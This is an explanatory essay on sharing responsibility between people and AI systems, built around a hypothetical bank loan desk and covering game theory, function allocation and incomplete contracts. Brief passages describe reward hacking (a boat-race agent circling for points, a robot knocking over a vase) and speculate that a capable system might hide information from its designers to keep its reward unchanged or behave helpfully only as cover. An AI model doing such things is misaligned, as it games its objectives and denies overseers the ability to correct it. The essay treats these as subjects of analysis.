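# Dividing responsibility in teams of humans and AI systems, and how their objectives come into conflict

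## What does it mean to share responsibility in a team of people and AI systems?

A hybrid team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose actions jointly produce an outcome. Examples include a radiologist working with an image-reading program and a purchasing department whose software agents order stock while staff approve the larger orders. Every organisation must decide who is responsible for which part of its work. This is harder in hybrid teams because some members cannot be sued or punished, and an AI system's choices may promote goals other than those of the people around it. Economists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have worked on the problem, often using the same words for different things.

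At the lending desk of a hypothetical mid-sized bank, an AI system bought from a vendor scores each application out of 100, and a loan officer decides whether to approve it. Two reviewers must also sign off on loans above £250,000. A furniture importer applies for £400,000, and the owner's sister guarantees the loan after the officer assures her that the desk has checked the firm's accounts. Nobody has checked them, and they overstate sales by half. The system gives the application 84, the officer approves it, and both reviewers sign. Eight months later the firm collapses. The sister loses her savings repaying part of the loan, and the bank loses the rest.

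Each party can blame another. The officer relied on a score that had rarely been wrong. The first reviewer assumed the second would read the accounts, and the second assumed the first already had. The vendor sold the score as advice for officers who would also do their own reading. The managers had introduced the double signature to stop loans like this one.

### Four senses of "responsible"

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and shows that all three parts can vary. The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a system's output, something a person or institution did or failed to do, or a consequence of these. At the desk, the score, the approval, the unread accounts and the sister's loss are separate occurrences, and a party can be responsible for one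 but not another. "Is responsible for" has four senses, which the paper adapts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Role responsibility* is the duty an actor has, before anything happens, to make sure some part of the work goes properly. Porter and colleagues count a role as well assigned only if it is clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the actor's other duties. The reviewers' role is not clear, because the bank required two signatures but did not specify who would read what.

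*Causal responsibility* means having made a difference to whether an outcome occurred. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened anyway, but that test fails when contributions duplicate each other. Suppose the bank had needed the officer's approval and only one reviewer's signature, but two reviewers signed. Removing either signature would not have stopped the loan, so under the simple test neither reviewer was a cause. Porter and colleagues therefore use a condition from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The officer's approval and the first reviewer's signature are together sufficient for the payout, but the approval alone is not, so the first reviewer is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second reviewer.

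An actor has *moral responsibility* for an occurrence when it is fitting to blame or credit them for it. According to Porter and colleagues, the actor must have caused the occurrence, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

*Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. The main route to compensation in common-law countries is a negligence claim, in which the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

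A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. To see this, we can add two people to the story: an internal auditor who samples old loans each quarter and had not yet reached this one, and a clerk in another department who knew the accounts were false and kept quiet to avoid trouble.

| Party | Role responsibility | Causal responsibility for the payout | Moral responsibility | Liability to the sister |
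|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | A task, but no duties | Yes | No | No |
| Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the false assurance at least | Possible, in negligence |
| Bank, as employer | Yes | Yes | Only if its managers were at fault | Yes, if the officer was negligent |
| Auditor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clerk | None for this loan | Yes, by keeping silent | Yes | Probably not |

The bank's liability in the table does not depend on any fault of its managers, because the law can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong (vicarious liability). The officer's entry depends on the facts. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023 preprint) works through a comparable case at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is on course to hit another vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can act. The ship switches to autonomous mode, its salt-covered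 cameras miss the other vessel, and several sailors die. The missing command is one cause of the collision, but the operator could not have sent it and so is not to blame for the omission. Similarly, if the importer's forgery had been too good for any reader to detect, the reviewers would still have neglected their role, but their neglect would have made no difference to the loss.

The entries for the AI system rest on a legal claim and a moral one, and the legal claim is firmer. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it can neither hold legal duties nor owe damages. The moral claim is an argument by Porter and colleagues that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. This is open to challenge, because language models regularly decline requests, and a defender of the argument has to explain why such a refusal is not a choice. Porter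 and colleagues also address the objection that their argument is inconsistent with blaming banks, which have no minds of their own either. They reply that a bank's moral agency reduces to that of its members, who can choose and foresee. Whichever side is right, the sister cannot recover her savings from a scoring program. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that because an AI teammate cannot be entirely responsible for what it does, it is unclear how responsibility spreads across the rest of the team.

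### Adviser, delegate, peer, coordinator

The answer depends partly on the system's role. At the desk, it is an adviser that makes recommendations while a person decides. The bank could instead make it a delegate that approves loans under £10,000 alone, or a peer that assesses every file, as the officer does, before the two compare results. The system could also be a coordinator that chooses which reviewer gets each file and how long the review may take.

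Researchers have studied these forms very unevenly. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, classified 54 experiments by how the members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led and how they communicated. Their labels differ from the four above, but most of their five clusters map onto them:

| Cluster | Studies | Make-up | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|---|
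| AI Assistant | 18 | One person and one AI system; the person has the final say | Adviser |
| Ad hoc Dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different jobs and shared leadership | Mixed |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 6 | One person and one AI system that need each other to finish; one is in charge | Often delegate |
| Paired Equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI system in the same role | Peer |
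| Group Equanimity | 3 | Three or more members in the same role | Peer |

The AI system managed others in only 2 of the experiments and advised others in 32, whereas people managed in 20 and advised in 4. The search covered only papers from before April 2025 with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so these figures describe a research field, not workplaces in general. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that software in ride-hailing and logistics already assigns and orders the work of human staff and sets their performance measures. They cite a growing literature that links such systems to stress and worse jobs. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, ranks authority over how several actors divide and time their work as the form of delegation that most influences a system's behaviour.

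Definitions of delegation also differ on what a person hands over. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. Tomašev and colleagues define it more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. If Porter and colleagues are right, the broader definition cannot fully apply when the delegate is an AI system, because the bank can transfer the task and the power to approve loans, but the moral and legal duties stay with the bank and its staff. The system may still have wide discretion, because people instruct AI agents in loose everyday language. For example, the instruction to "approve sound small-business loans quickly" doesn't define "sound", so the system's behaviour determines which loans count as sound.

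Hughes and Habli found no experiment in which people and AI systems deliberately held opposing views. This is unsurprising, because the usual definitions of a team, including the one Lou and colleagues adopt, require shared goals. Research that uses such a definition can reveal little about what happens when goals differ.

### What it means for an AI system to have an objective

From here on, an AI system's objective means whatever its choices reliably promote, whether or not the system feels, wants or understands anything. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) provides a way to measure this. In the paper, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising for that goal. For example, a mouse in a maze is directed at the cheese if assuming that it is heading there predicts its turns well. If the mouse wanders at random,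 the assumption doesn't help predict them.

The calculation compares predictions from the most random pattern of choice that would reach a given level of success at the supposed goal with predictions from pure chance. Suppose the goal is to lend only to firms that repay, and every file offers two options, approve or refuse, with equal stakes. A system that always picks the option favouring repayment scores 1 bit per decision. One that does so in nine files out of ten scores 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.53 bits, and one that does so half the time scores zero. The analyst can then test a rival goal, such as approving as many loans as possible, and see which goal predicts the choices better. That goal may differ from the *specified reward*, the measure that the vendor trained the system to maximise. The same test works for the officer, whose choices may turn out to promote a sales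 bonus.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such a score measures only how well a model fits a system, not an objective fact about the system. One of their reasons is that goals can be described more or less finely. A mouse might be seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. At the desk, "loans that are repaid" and "loans that do not fail within a year" recommend the same choices for most files, and a year of records might not separate them. The objection is sound, but it does little to undermine the modest use of the word. If two descriptions predict the same choices in every situation, it makes no practical difference which one the bank uses, and if they don't, the bank needs to find where they differ. The objection does mean that an ascribed objective is only as reliable as the range of situations it was inferred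 from. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable, since a system with a different objective may behave helpfully because doing so serves that objective too.

### Three games at the desk

Once both parties have objectives in this sense, game theory can describe how they fit together. Each file has two parts that may contain a fault: the firm's accounts and the collateral (the property the bank can seize if the firm defaults). The officer and the system each have time to examine one part thoroughly. In each cell below, the first number is the officer's payoff and the second is how well the outcome serves the system's objective.

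In a *common-payoff game* every party gains or loses by the same amount. That is the situation if both objectives are simply a sound loan book:

| | System examines accounts | System examines collateral |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer examines accounts** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Officer examines collateral** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

A team can fail even when its members want the same thing. If each party picks a part of each file at random, half the files will have a part that nobody examined. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how AI systems learn from rewards, mentions another difficulty in games with shared interests, which is working out how much each member contributed to the result. A simple rule about who reads what would prevent the gaps in coverage, but it wouldn't settle how much each member contributed.

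Now suppose that accounts take longer to examine. The officer falls behind on other files, and the vendor has trained the system to economise on computing time. Each party still gains from covering both parts, but gains more if the other does the accounts:

| | System examines accounts | System examines collateral |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer examines accounts** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Officer examines collateral** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

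This is a *mixed-motive game*, in which the parties can gain by cooperating but compete over how to divide the gains. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who described such a relation as a "mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition". If the two parties cannot settle who does the accounts, the balanced outcome is for each to take them a quarter of the time. Nobody then reads the accounts in nine files out of sixteen, and each party averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by always doing the tedious part. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" for this kind of waste, meaning an outcome of a mixed-motive game that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the other.

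Finally, suppose that management will move money between staff and software next year according to who finds more faults, that most faults lie in the accounts, and that the vendor has tuned the system to win the budget:

| | System examines accounts | System examines collateral |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer examines accounts** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Officer examines collateral** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in every cell now add up to zero, so the two parties' interests are directly opposed. Each party does better by examining the accounts, whatever the other does, so both examine them and nobody looks at the collateral. The bank bears the cost. It is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf the work is done, and it has no move in this game.

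Purely opposed interests are rare among the possible games, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), although this does not show how often each kind of game occurs in offices. Mixed motives are probably normal even in good teams. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of footballers who all want their side to win but would each also like to score. The tables assume that the system's choices respond to the payoffs. A fixed scoring formula does not respond to payoffs, so the real player is the vendor. The assumption suits agents that plan or continue to learn, and *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats AI agents as strategic players in this way.

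Two questions remain. The first is why it is so hard to fix the division of responsibility beforehand, even though the bank could have prevented this loss with one sentence about who reads the accounts. Because of this difficulty, agreements stay incomplete, and the person with the formal right to decide may not be the one with real control. The second question is where conflicts between human and AI objectives come from. They may be failures of a relationship everyone meant to be cooperative, as when the officer and the system both examine the collateral or a vendor trains the system on the wrong measure. They may also come from competition for budgets, approval or power, in which case both parties can do exactly what their objectives recommend and still clash.

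## Why not give each task to whoever does it best?

The bank could decide who reads the accounts by measuring how well the officer and the system do each part of the work and giving each part to the better one. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, call this *function allocation* and have argued about it since the 1950s.

### From a list of strengths to levels of automation

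Most histories begin with Henneman, Frick and colleagues' *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. According to its "Fitts list", people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine operations, calculating and doing many things at once.

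Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But it came with a warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and an acknowledgement that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. The warning was sound, since programs that read medical images now compete with people at recognising patterns.

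The list assigns each task entirely to either people or machines. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank instead proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without consulting anyone. At one middle level the computer acts on its suggestion only if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless a person vetoes the suggestion within a set time. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that the level can differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The bank could therefore fully automate the collection of company records and still leave approval to the officer. The scale gives no rule for choosing a level, and it sets one level for a whole type of task, even though some loan files are much harder than others.

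### Routing each case

A finer method assigns each file separately. The bank estimates each party's expected loss on the file, which is the cost of every possible mistake multiplied by the chance of that party making it, all added together. If party *j* makes mistake *k* on file *x* with probability *p*ⱼₖ(*x*), and the mistake costs *c*ₖ, the expected loss is

*L*ⱼ(*x*) = Σₖ *p*ⱼₖ(*x*) · *c*ₖ

and the file goes to whichever party has the lower *L*.

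Suppose that 80% of the bank's files are routine and 20% are unusual. The system is right on 92% of routine files and 70% of unusual ones, and the officer is right on 85% of both. If all mistakes cost the same, the rule sends routine files to the system and unusual files to the officer. The bank then gets 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 85% = 90.6% of its decisions right. A year later the vendor supplies a new model that is right on 97% of routine files and 93% of unusual ones.

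| Arrangement | Correct with old model | Correct with new model |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides every file | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| System decides every file | 87.6% | 96.2% |
| Split, with perfect sorting | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Split, with a quarter of unusual files mistaken for routine | 89.9% | 95.0% |

With the old model, the split beats either party alone, even when the sorting is imperfect. Too much caution does more harm. If the sorter sends the officer every unusual file but also a quarter of the routine ones, accuracy falls to 89.2% and the officer's workload doubles.

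With the new model, the old split is worse than leaving everything to the system. Sorting mistakes that send unusual files to the system instead of the officer now improve the result, because the system judges those files more accurately. The bank could easily miss this, because a manager who saw accuracy rise from 90.6% to 94.6% would have no obvious reason to think the division was out of date.

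Unequal costs can reverse the assignment. Suppose a wrong approval costs the bank £40,000 and a wrong refusal costs it £4,000. The old model's 8% error rate on routine files is split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, so its expected loss is £1,760 a file. The officer is more cautious and makes 2% wrong approvals and 13% wrong refusals, for an expected loss of £1,320. The officer should then take the routine files despite making almost twice as many mistakes. These figures count only the bank's losses. Including the savings of a guarantor like the importer's sister would raise the cost of a wrong approval, so somebody has to decide whose losses count before applying the rule.

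A person or program also has to decide who does each task. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained an AI manager to do this in a driving simulation with a team of one human driver and one automated driver. One driver has control at a time and keeps it until the car breaks a limit, for example by coming too close to another vehicle. The manager then picks who drives next, and may pick the same driver again. It learns from rewards and penalties for the results, without information about either driver's goals. When one driver was much better, the manager learned to recognise this. When the two were more evenly matched, the team's performance in some cases reached about 187% of the better driver's performance alone.

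Handing over control is disruptive, so the manager also has to learn not to do it too often. In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), the same researchers set the manager's reward at 1 − tanh(νρ) when the team reaches its goal and −tanh(νρ) when it fails, where ρ is the number of times the manager stepped in and ν is the weight on each intervention. With ν = 0.1, success after two interventions earns 0.80, but success after ten earns only 0.24. In small grid-shaped mazes, the manager's choices were optimal or close to it in both route length and number of delegations. Both studies assume that the team members have finished learning and that a designer has already specified which situations call for a decision, but a loan desk with changing staff and software can't rely on either assumption.

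### What the routing rule leaves out

The rule works only if the sorter can recognize an unusual file. The importer's false accounts looked like those of a healthy firm, so the file scored well. A system's confidence in its answer offers little protection, because it comes from the same misleading data as the answer.

*Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014), a review of the research, points out that dividing tasks among people and machines also creates coordination tasks, and that each member must be able to handle its whole set of tasks, coordination included. Suppose the system reads the accounts while the officer values the collateral. The officer may count a warehouse as collateral when the accounts show that the firm only rents it. The officer needs to be told, and the accuracy figures for the two tasks do not measure how reliably this happens.

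Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, study the problem with four simulated agents in a maze. A red square is a token for the agent whose role is to collect tokens, but a trap for others. An agent that reports a red square therefore has to explain what the square means for its own role, and sending a message uses a turn it could have spent moving. Baber and colleagues also argue that if teammates have little trust in the most capable member, the next most capable may be a better choice. They define trust as a combination of capability, predictability and integrity, where integrity means respecting the team's priorities and its legal and ethical limits. At the bank, for example, officers who distrust a very accurate system may redo every file it handles, and the bank then saves no time by using it.

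Automating the easy part of a job changes the part that is left. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on industrial process control. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skills they need in an emergency. Watching is also hard, because people cannot pay close attention for long to a screen on which almost nothing happens. Operators of a highly automated plant may therefore need more training than their predecessors, although the designers hoped to depend on them less.

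In the loan example, the officer achieved 85% accuracy while handling every kind of file. An officer who sees only unusual files may gradually forget what ordinary accounts look like, and a new recruit may never learn. If the officer's accuracy on unusual files fell to 70%, the split would do no better than the old model alone. This loss of skill is separate from the temptation to check less carefully as a system improves. It also affects role responsibility, because someone who is out of practice in a role can become unable to fulfil it.

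A partial remedy is to send the officer a random sample of the files the sorter has labelled routine. In 1,000 files with the sorting errors described above, 850 carry that label and 50 of those are actually unusual, so a sample of 100 would contain about six unusual files. The officer stays in practice and the bank learns how often the sorter is wrong, but if the system is better at routine files, the officer will make more mistakes on the ones in the sample.

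AI agents are changing people's jobs in a similar way. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, who used agents to repair and speed up ageing scientific programs. Much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying the results. Mathematicians face the same shift. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Checking such work takes much of the skill that people used to build by doing it themselves.

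### Do combinations beat their best member?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone used a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, to examine whether people and AI systems do better together. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI system. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, report the main results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. A negative number means that the combination did worse than its better member alone.

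| Experiments | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but not as well as the better of the two, person or AI, did alone. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, went better than decision tasks and showed gains. But whether the person or the AI was better alone predicted the results much more strongly than the type of task. A likely explanation is that people who are better than the system overall can also tell when its advice is wrong, while less able people overrule it when it is right.

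These results are not evidence against routing itself, because in most of the experiments a person received a system's advice and then made the final decision. Very few experiments divided the work between them in advance. The officer in the example is slightly less accurate overall than the old model, 85% against 87.6%. Giving the officer the final say on every file would therefore match the situation in which combining the two tended to hurt performance. The split succeeds because it leaves the files that the system handles better to the system.

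The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but the finding that results depend on relative ability will probably outlast the others. It implies that the same arrangement can go from improving results to worsening them when a better model arrives. Most evidence from 2026 concerns a different arrangement, in which agents do the work and people step in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successes between January and July on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People were evidently still contributing to long tasks, but the figure does not show whether people and agents together did better than a person working alone, so it neither confirms nor overturns the meta-analysis.

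Based on the earlier results, Afroogh and colleagues propose choosing the system's role by the risk and complexity of the task. The system would do simple, low-risk work alone. A person would lead complex, high-risk work, and the system would present arguments against the person's conclusions. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of medical care by Dai and Singh that found a more complicated pattern. AI was best used to screen low-risk patients before they saw a specialist and to give a second opinion on high-risk patients afterwards. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was best not to use AI at all.

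### How quickly a division goes out of date

Complexity is an unreliable guide to what AI systems do badly, and success rates change fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

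A change of this size can reverse a sensible decision about what to delegate. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. At March's 77% failure rate, delegating takes 1 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.3 hours on average, so the researcher should keep the task. At October's 54% failure rate, it takes 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.6 hours, so the researcher should delegate it.

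OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so part of the rise could reflect better choices about delegation. This makes such figures hard to use for assigning tasks, because they describe the tasks people handed over, while the next decision concerns tasks people have so far kept. Other measures count different things but also suggest rapid change. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision.

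Repeated testing would help, but it is becoming more difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for the testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* advises designers to settle the allocation before they create the technology and its interfaces. That is good advice for a control room that will run for decades with the same equipment, but it is much harder to follow when the success rate on a type of task doubles in seven months.

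### Mapping decisions as well as tasks

Even an accurate and current division of tasks can leave responsibility unclear, because the division specifies who performs each task but not who answers for the choices made along the way. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers also map *decision points*, where a person or system has a choice of action, and *responsibility points*, where that person or system identifies the consequences of its decisions. Designers find both by starting from Cognitive Work Analysis, a method for describing a work system's purposes, priorities and functions, and who could carry out those functions.

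A map of this kind for the loan desk, with the routing rule added, might look like this:

| Function | Decision point | Responsibility point |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the file | Label it routine or unusual | None; nobody follows up wrong labels |
| Approve the loan | Rely on the score or ask to see the accounts | The officer's talk with the sister, who stands to lose her savings |
| Sign as second reviewer | Read the accounts or sign without reading | None; each reviewer assumes that the other has read them |

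An ordinary list of functions would show that every task has someone to do it. The map also shows that two of the three choices are made without anyone considering their consequences. It draws attention to the sorting step, which is easy to overlook because it seems to come before the real work, although a wrong label can decide the outcome. These gaps do not depend on anyone's accuracy, so a new model would not close them. The bank still has to decide who should take responsibility at each point, and whether that person has the time and information to do so.

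The allocation of tasks needs revising whenever a new system changes the work. Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) argue in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* that responsibility cannot pass to the AI system, so organisations must design human oversight into the work around it. In one of their examples, an AI system schedules road repairs. Highway engineers might then need a new role confirming its schedule, or traffic managers might have to take on scheduling as well. Either change requires more coordination with everyone else. In their 2024 paper, Baber and colleagues suggested treating an allocation as a contract between the agent that performs a function and the agents it affects. Such a contract would need terms for models and types of work that do not exist when the parties agree to it.

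## Why can't the division of responsibility be written down completely in advance?

A rule about who reads the accounts would have prevented the bank's problem with the furniture importer, but not the next unexpected problem, such as a software update that changes what a score of 84 means. Economists have long studied why agreements leave such cases out, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their answers to AI systems.

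Ideally, a principal and an agent would sign a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. The agent's interests would then match the principal's whatever happened. Even a small team could not write such a contract. If twenty yes-or-no facts about a file might matter, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and the contract would have to specify the right payment for every possible action in each of them.

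Drafters use general rules to save space, but these rules have unwritten exceptions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means this seemingly complete promise to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. An *incomplete contract* does not say what to do in every situation that may arise, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete.

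### Why agreements have gaps, and why rewards do too

For an AI system that learns from rewards, the specified reward serves as the contract. Unlike a contract, which can leave events out, a reward function gives a number for every action in every state. If the designers never considered an event, its value is whatever the formula happens to produce. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle around a group of targets and never finished the race, because circling earned more points than finishing.

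Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the event. The people who draft a loan contract cannot imagine every way the loan may fail, and neither can a robot's designers imagine every object it may meet. People leave other gaps because planning for a rare event may not be worth the money or time. For example, a bank would have to pay lawyers to write terms for borrowers who offer racehorses as collateral, and an engineer could spend a month on an equally rare case.

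Another problem is that some facts can't be verified. The bank can require a reviewer to open the accounts, because its software logs the opening, but it can't enforce an instruction to read them carefully, because a judge or manager can't tell a careful reader from someone who just left the file open. Similarly, the designers of an AI system may understand a goal that no known training method can reward.

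Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. The bank and the vendor might agree to renegotiate when the next model arrives, or rely on a court to settle disputes with better information than they have now. Similarly, developers sometimes release a system and plan to revise its reward after seeing how it behaves, but the system may cause harm before they revise it.

A party may also leave something out of a contract deliberately. Suppose the vendor knows that its scores are unreliable for importers. Proposing a clause about importers would reveal the weakness and lower the price, so the vendor doesn't mention them. The parallel with AI is looser here, because designers don't bargain with a system over its reward. But they do sometimes hide information from it, because a program may cope better with a new setting if it can't rely on peculiarities of the setting it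 learned in. A capable enough system might also withhold information from its designers to stop them from changing its reward.

### The vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but when it starts work, a vase of water is in its path. If the robot earns one point per box and can move ten boxes an hour by the direct route but only eight by going around the vase, it scores higher by knocking the vase over.

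A person paid £1 a box, under a contract that also doesn't mention vases, walks around the vase. The person knows that the employer might deduct the cost of a breakage or end the job, that other people would disapprove, and that breaking the vase would feel shameful. Law and custom add an implied term to the contract, and both parties can rely on this when they agree to an incomplete contract.

Designers who did not foresee the vase cannot set a penalty for breaking it, though a penalty of more than two points would change the robot's route in its first hour. They could penalise every change to the surroundings, but moving boxes is a change too. Breaking the vase is also sometimes the right choice, for example if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Even then, it could be the wrong choice if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the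 gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should not try to build in a fixed set of norms, which would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. A robot should instead be able to predict which actions the community around it would condemn, and treat that predicted condemnation as a penalty.

### How far language models fill the gaps

Language models have a large advantage over the robot, because they learn from text full of people praising, blaming and suing each other, and apologising. Many developers also train them on explicit norms, for example through constitutional AI, which *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats as a kind of contract inside the model. The developer writes a short list of principles, and the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. The developer then trains the model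 further on comparisons based on these principles.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested what models recommend when nobody has told them which values should come first. In one of the 20 business dilemmas, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must choose whether to keep producing while monitoring the levels or stop to find the source. Park ran each dilemma 50 times per model, then repeated it with an added sentence about shareholder returns, a looming bankruptcy or aggressive competitors. One pair of models was the same Llama model before and after its developer's alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and respect values such as safety and honesty.

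| Model | Dilemmas where it chose the safer or more principled option at least half the time | Cases where pressure reversed that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The Llama model had no consistent leaning before alignment training, but afterwards it filled almost every gap in the same direction. This is progress since the box-carrying robot, but the test was easier than the robot's problem. Each dilemma spelled out both options, whereas the robot would have had to notice that the vase mattered. The models were also small, and stronger ones may behave differently.

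It is also unclear whether the models were responding to the situation or following a fixed habit. A threat of bankruptcy does not make it acceptable to sell contaminated food, so refusing to switch may be what the surrounding community would want. Telling the two explanations apart would require dilemmas in which the right answer changes, as it does when the boxes hold medical equipment. Newer benchmarks on related problems include *BARC-Bench* (2026), which covers harmless requests with risky consequences, and *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which covers rule violations by persistent agents at work.

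*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) largely follows a legal tradition that separates *interpretation*, which means working out what the parties to a contract intended, from *construction*, which means supplying a term where they intended nothing. In an 1863 English case about the hire of a music hall that burned down, the court held that both sides' duties had depended on the hall's continued existence, although the contract did not say so. An AI agent at the loan desk interprets when it works out what the bank means by a "sound" loan. It does something closer to construction if it has to decide whether to warn a guarantor about suspicious accounts and nobody at the bank ever considered the question.

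A model may supply terms that the bank would not have chosen. In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups with competing claims on a company. Alignment training cut the share of rankings that put shareholders first from 69% to 28%, and raised the share that put customers first from 8% to 42%. Customers may deserve that priority, but if the bank doesn't specify an order, it leaves the decision to the model's vendor.

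### Who decides when the terms run out

*Residual control* is the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open. In the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that who holds this right affects what the parties do long before any gap appears. The holder has a stronger position in later bargaining, and people invest less in a project if they expect someone else to take the gains.

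For example, suppose the vendor could spend £60,000 adapting its system to small-business loans, which would create £100,000 of value. The bank could spend £30,000 organising its old loan records, which would create another £50,000. Neither party can verify the quality of the other's effort, so they can't require it in a contract. Once the money is spent, they bargain over the value created. Each receives what it would have if bargaining failed (its *disagreement point*), plus half of the remaining value.

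Those disagreement points depend on who controls the adapted system. If talks failed, a vendor with control could take the adaptation to other lenders and earn £40,000. A bank with control could get £30,000 of value from its records without the vendor's help. The party without control would get nothing from its investment. With control, the vendor can therefore expect 40,000 + (100,000 − 40,000)/2 = £70,000 from its £60,000 investment. Without control, it can expect only £50,000, so it doesn't invest.

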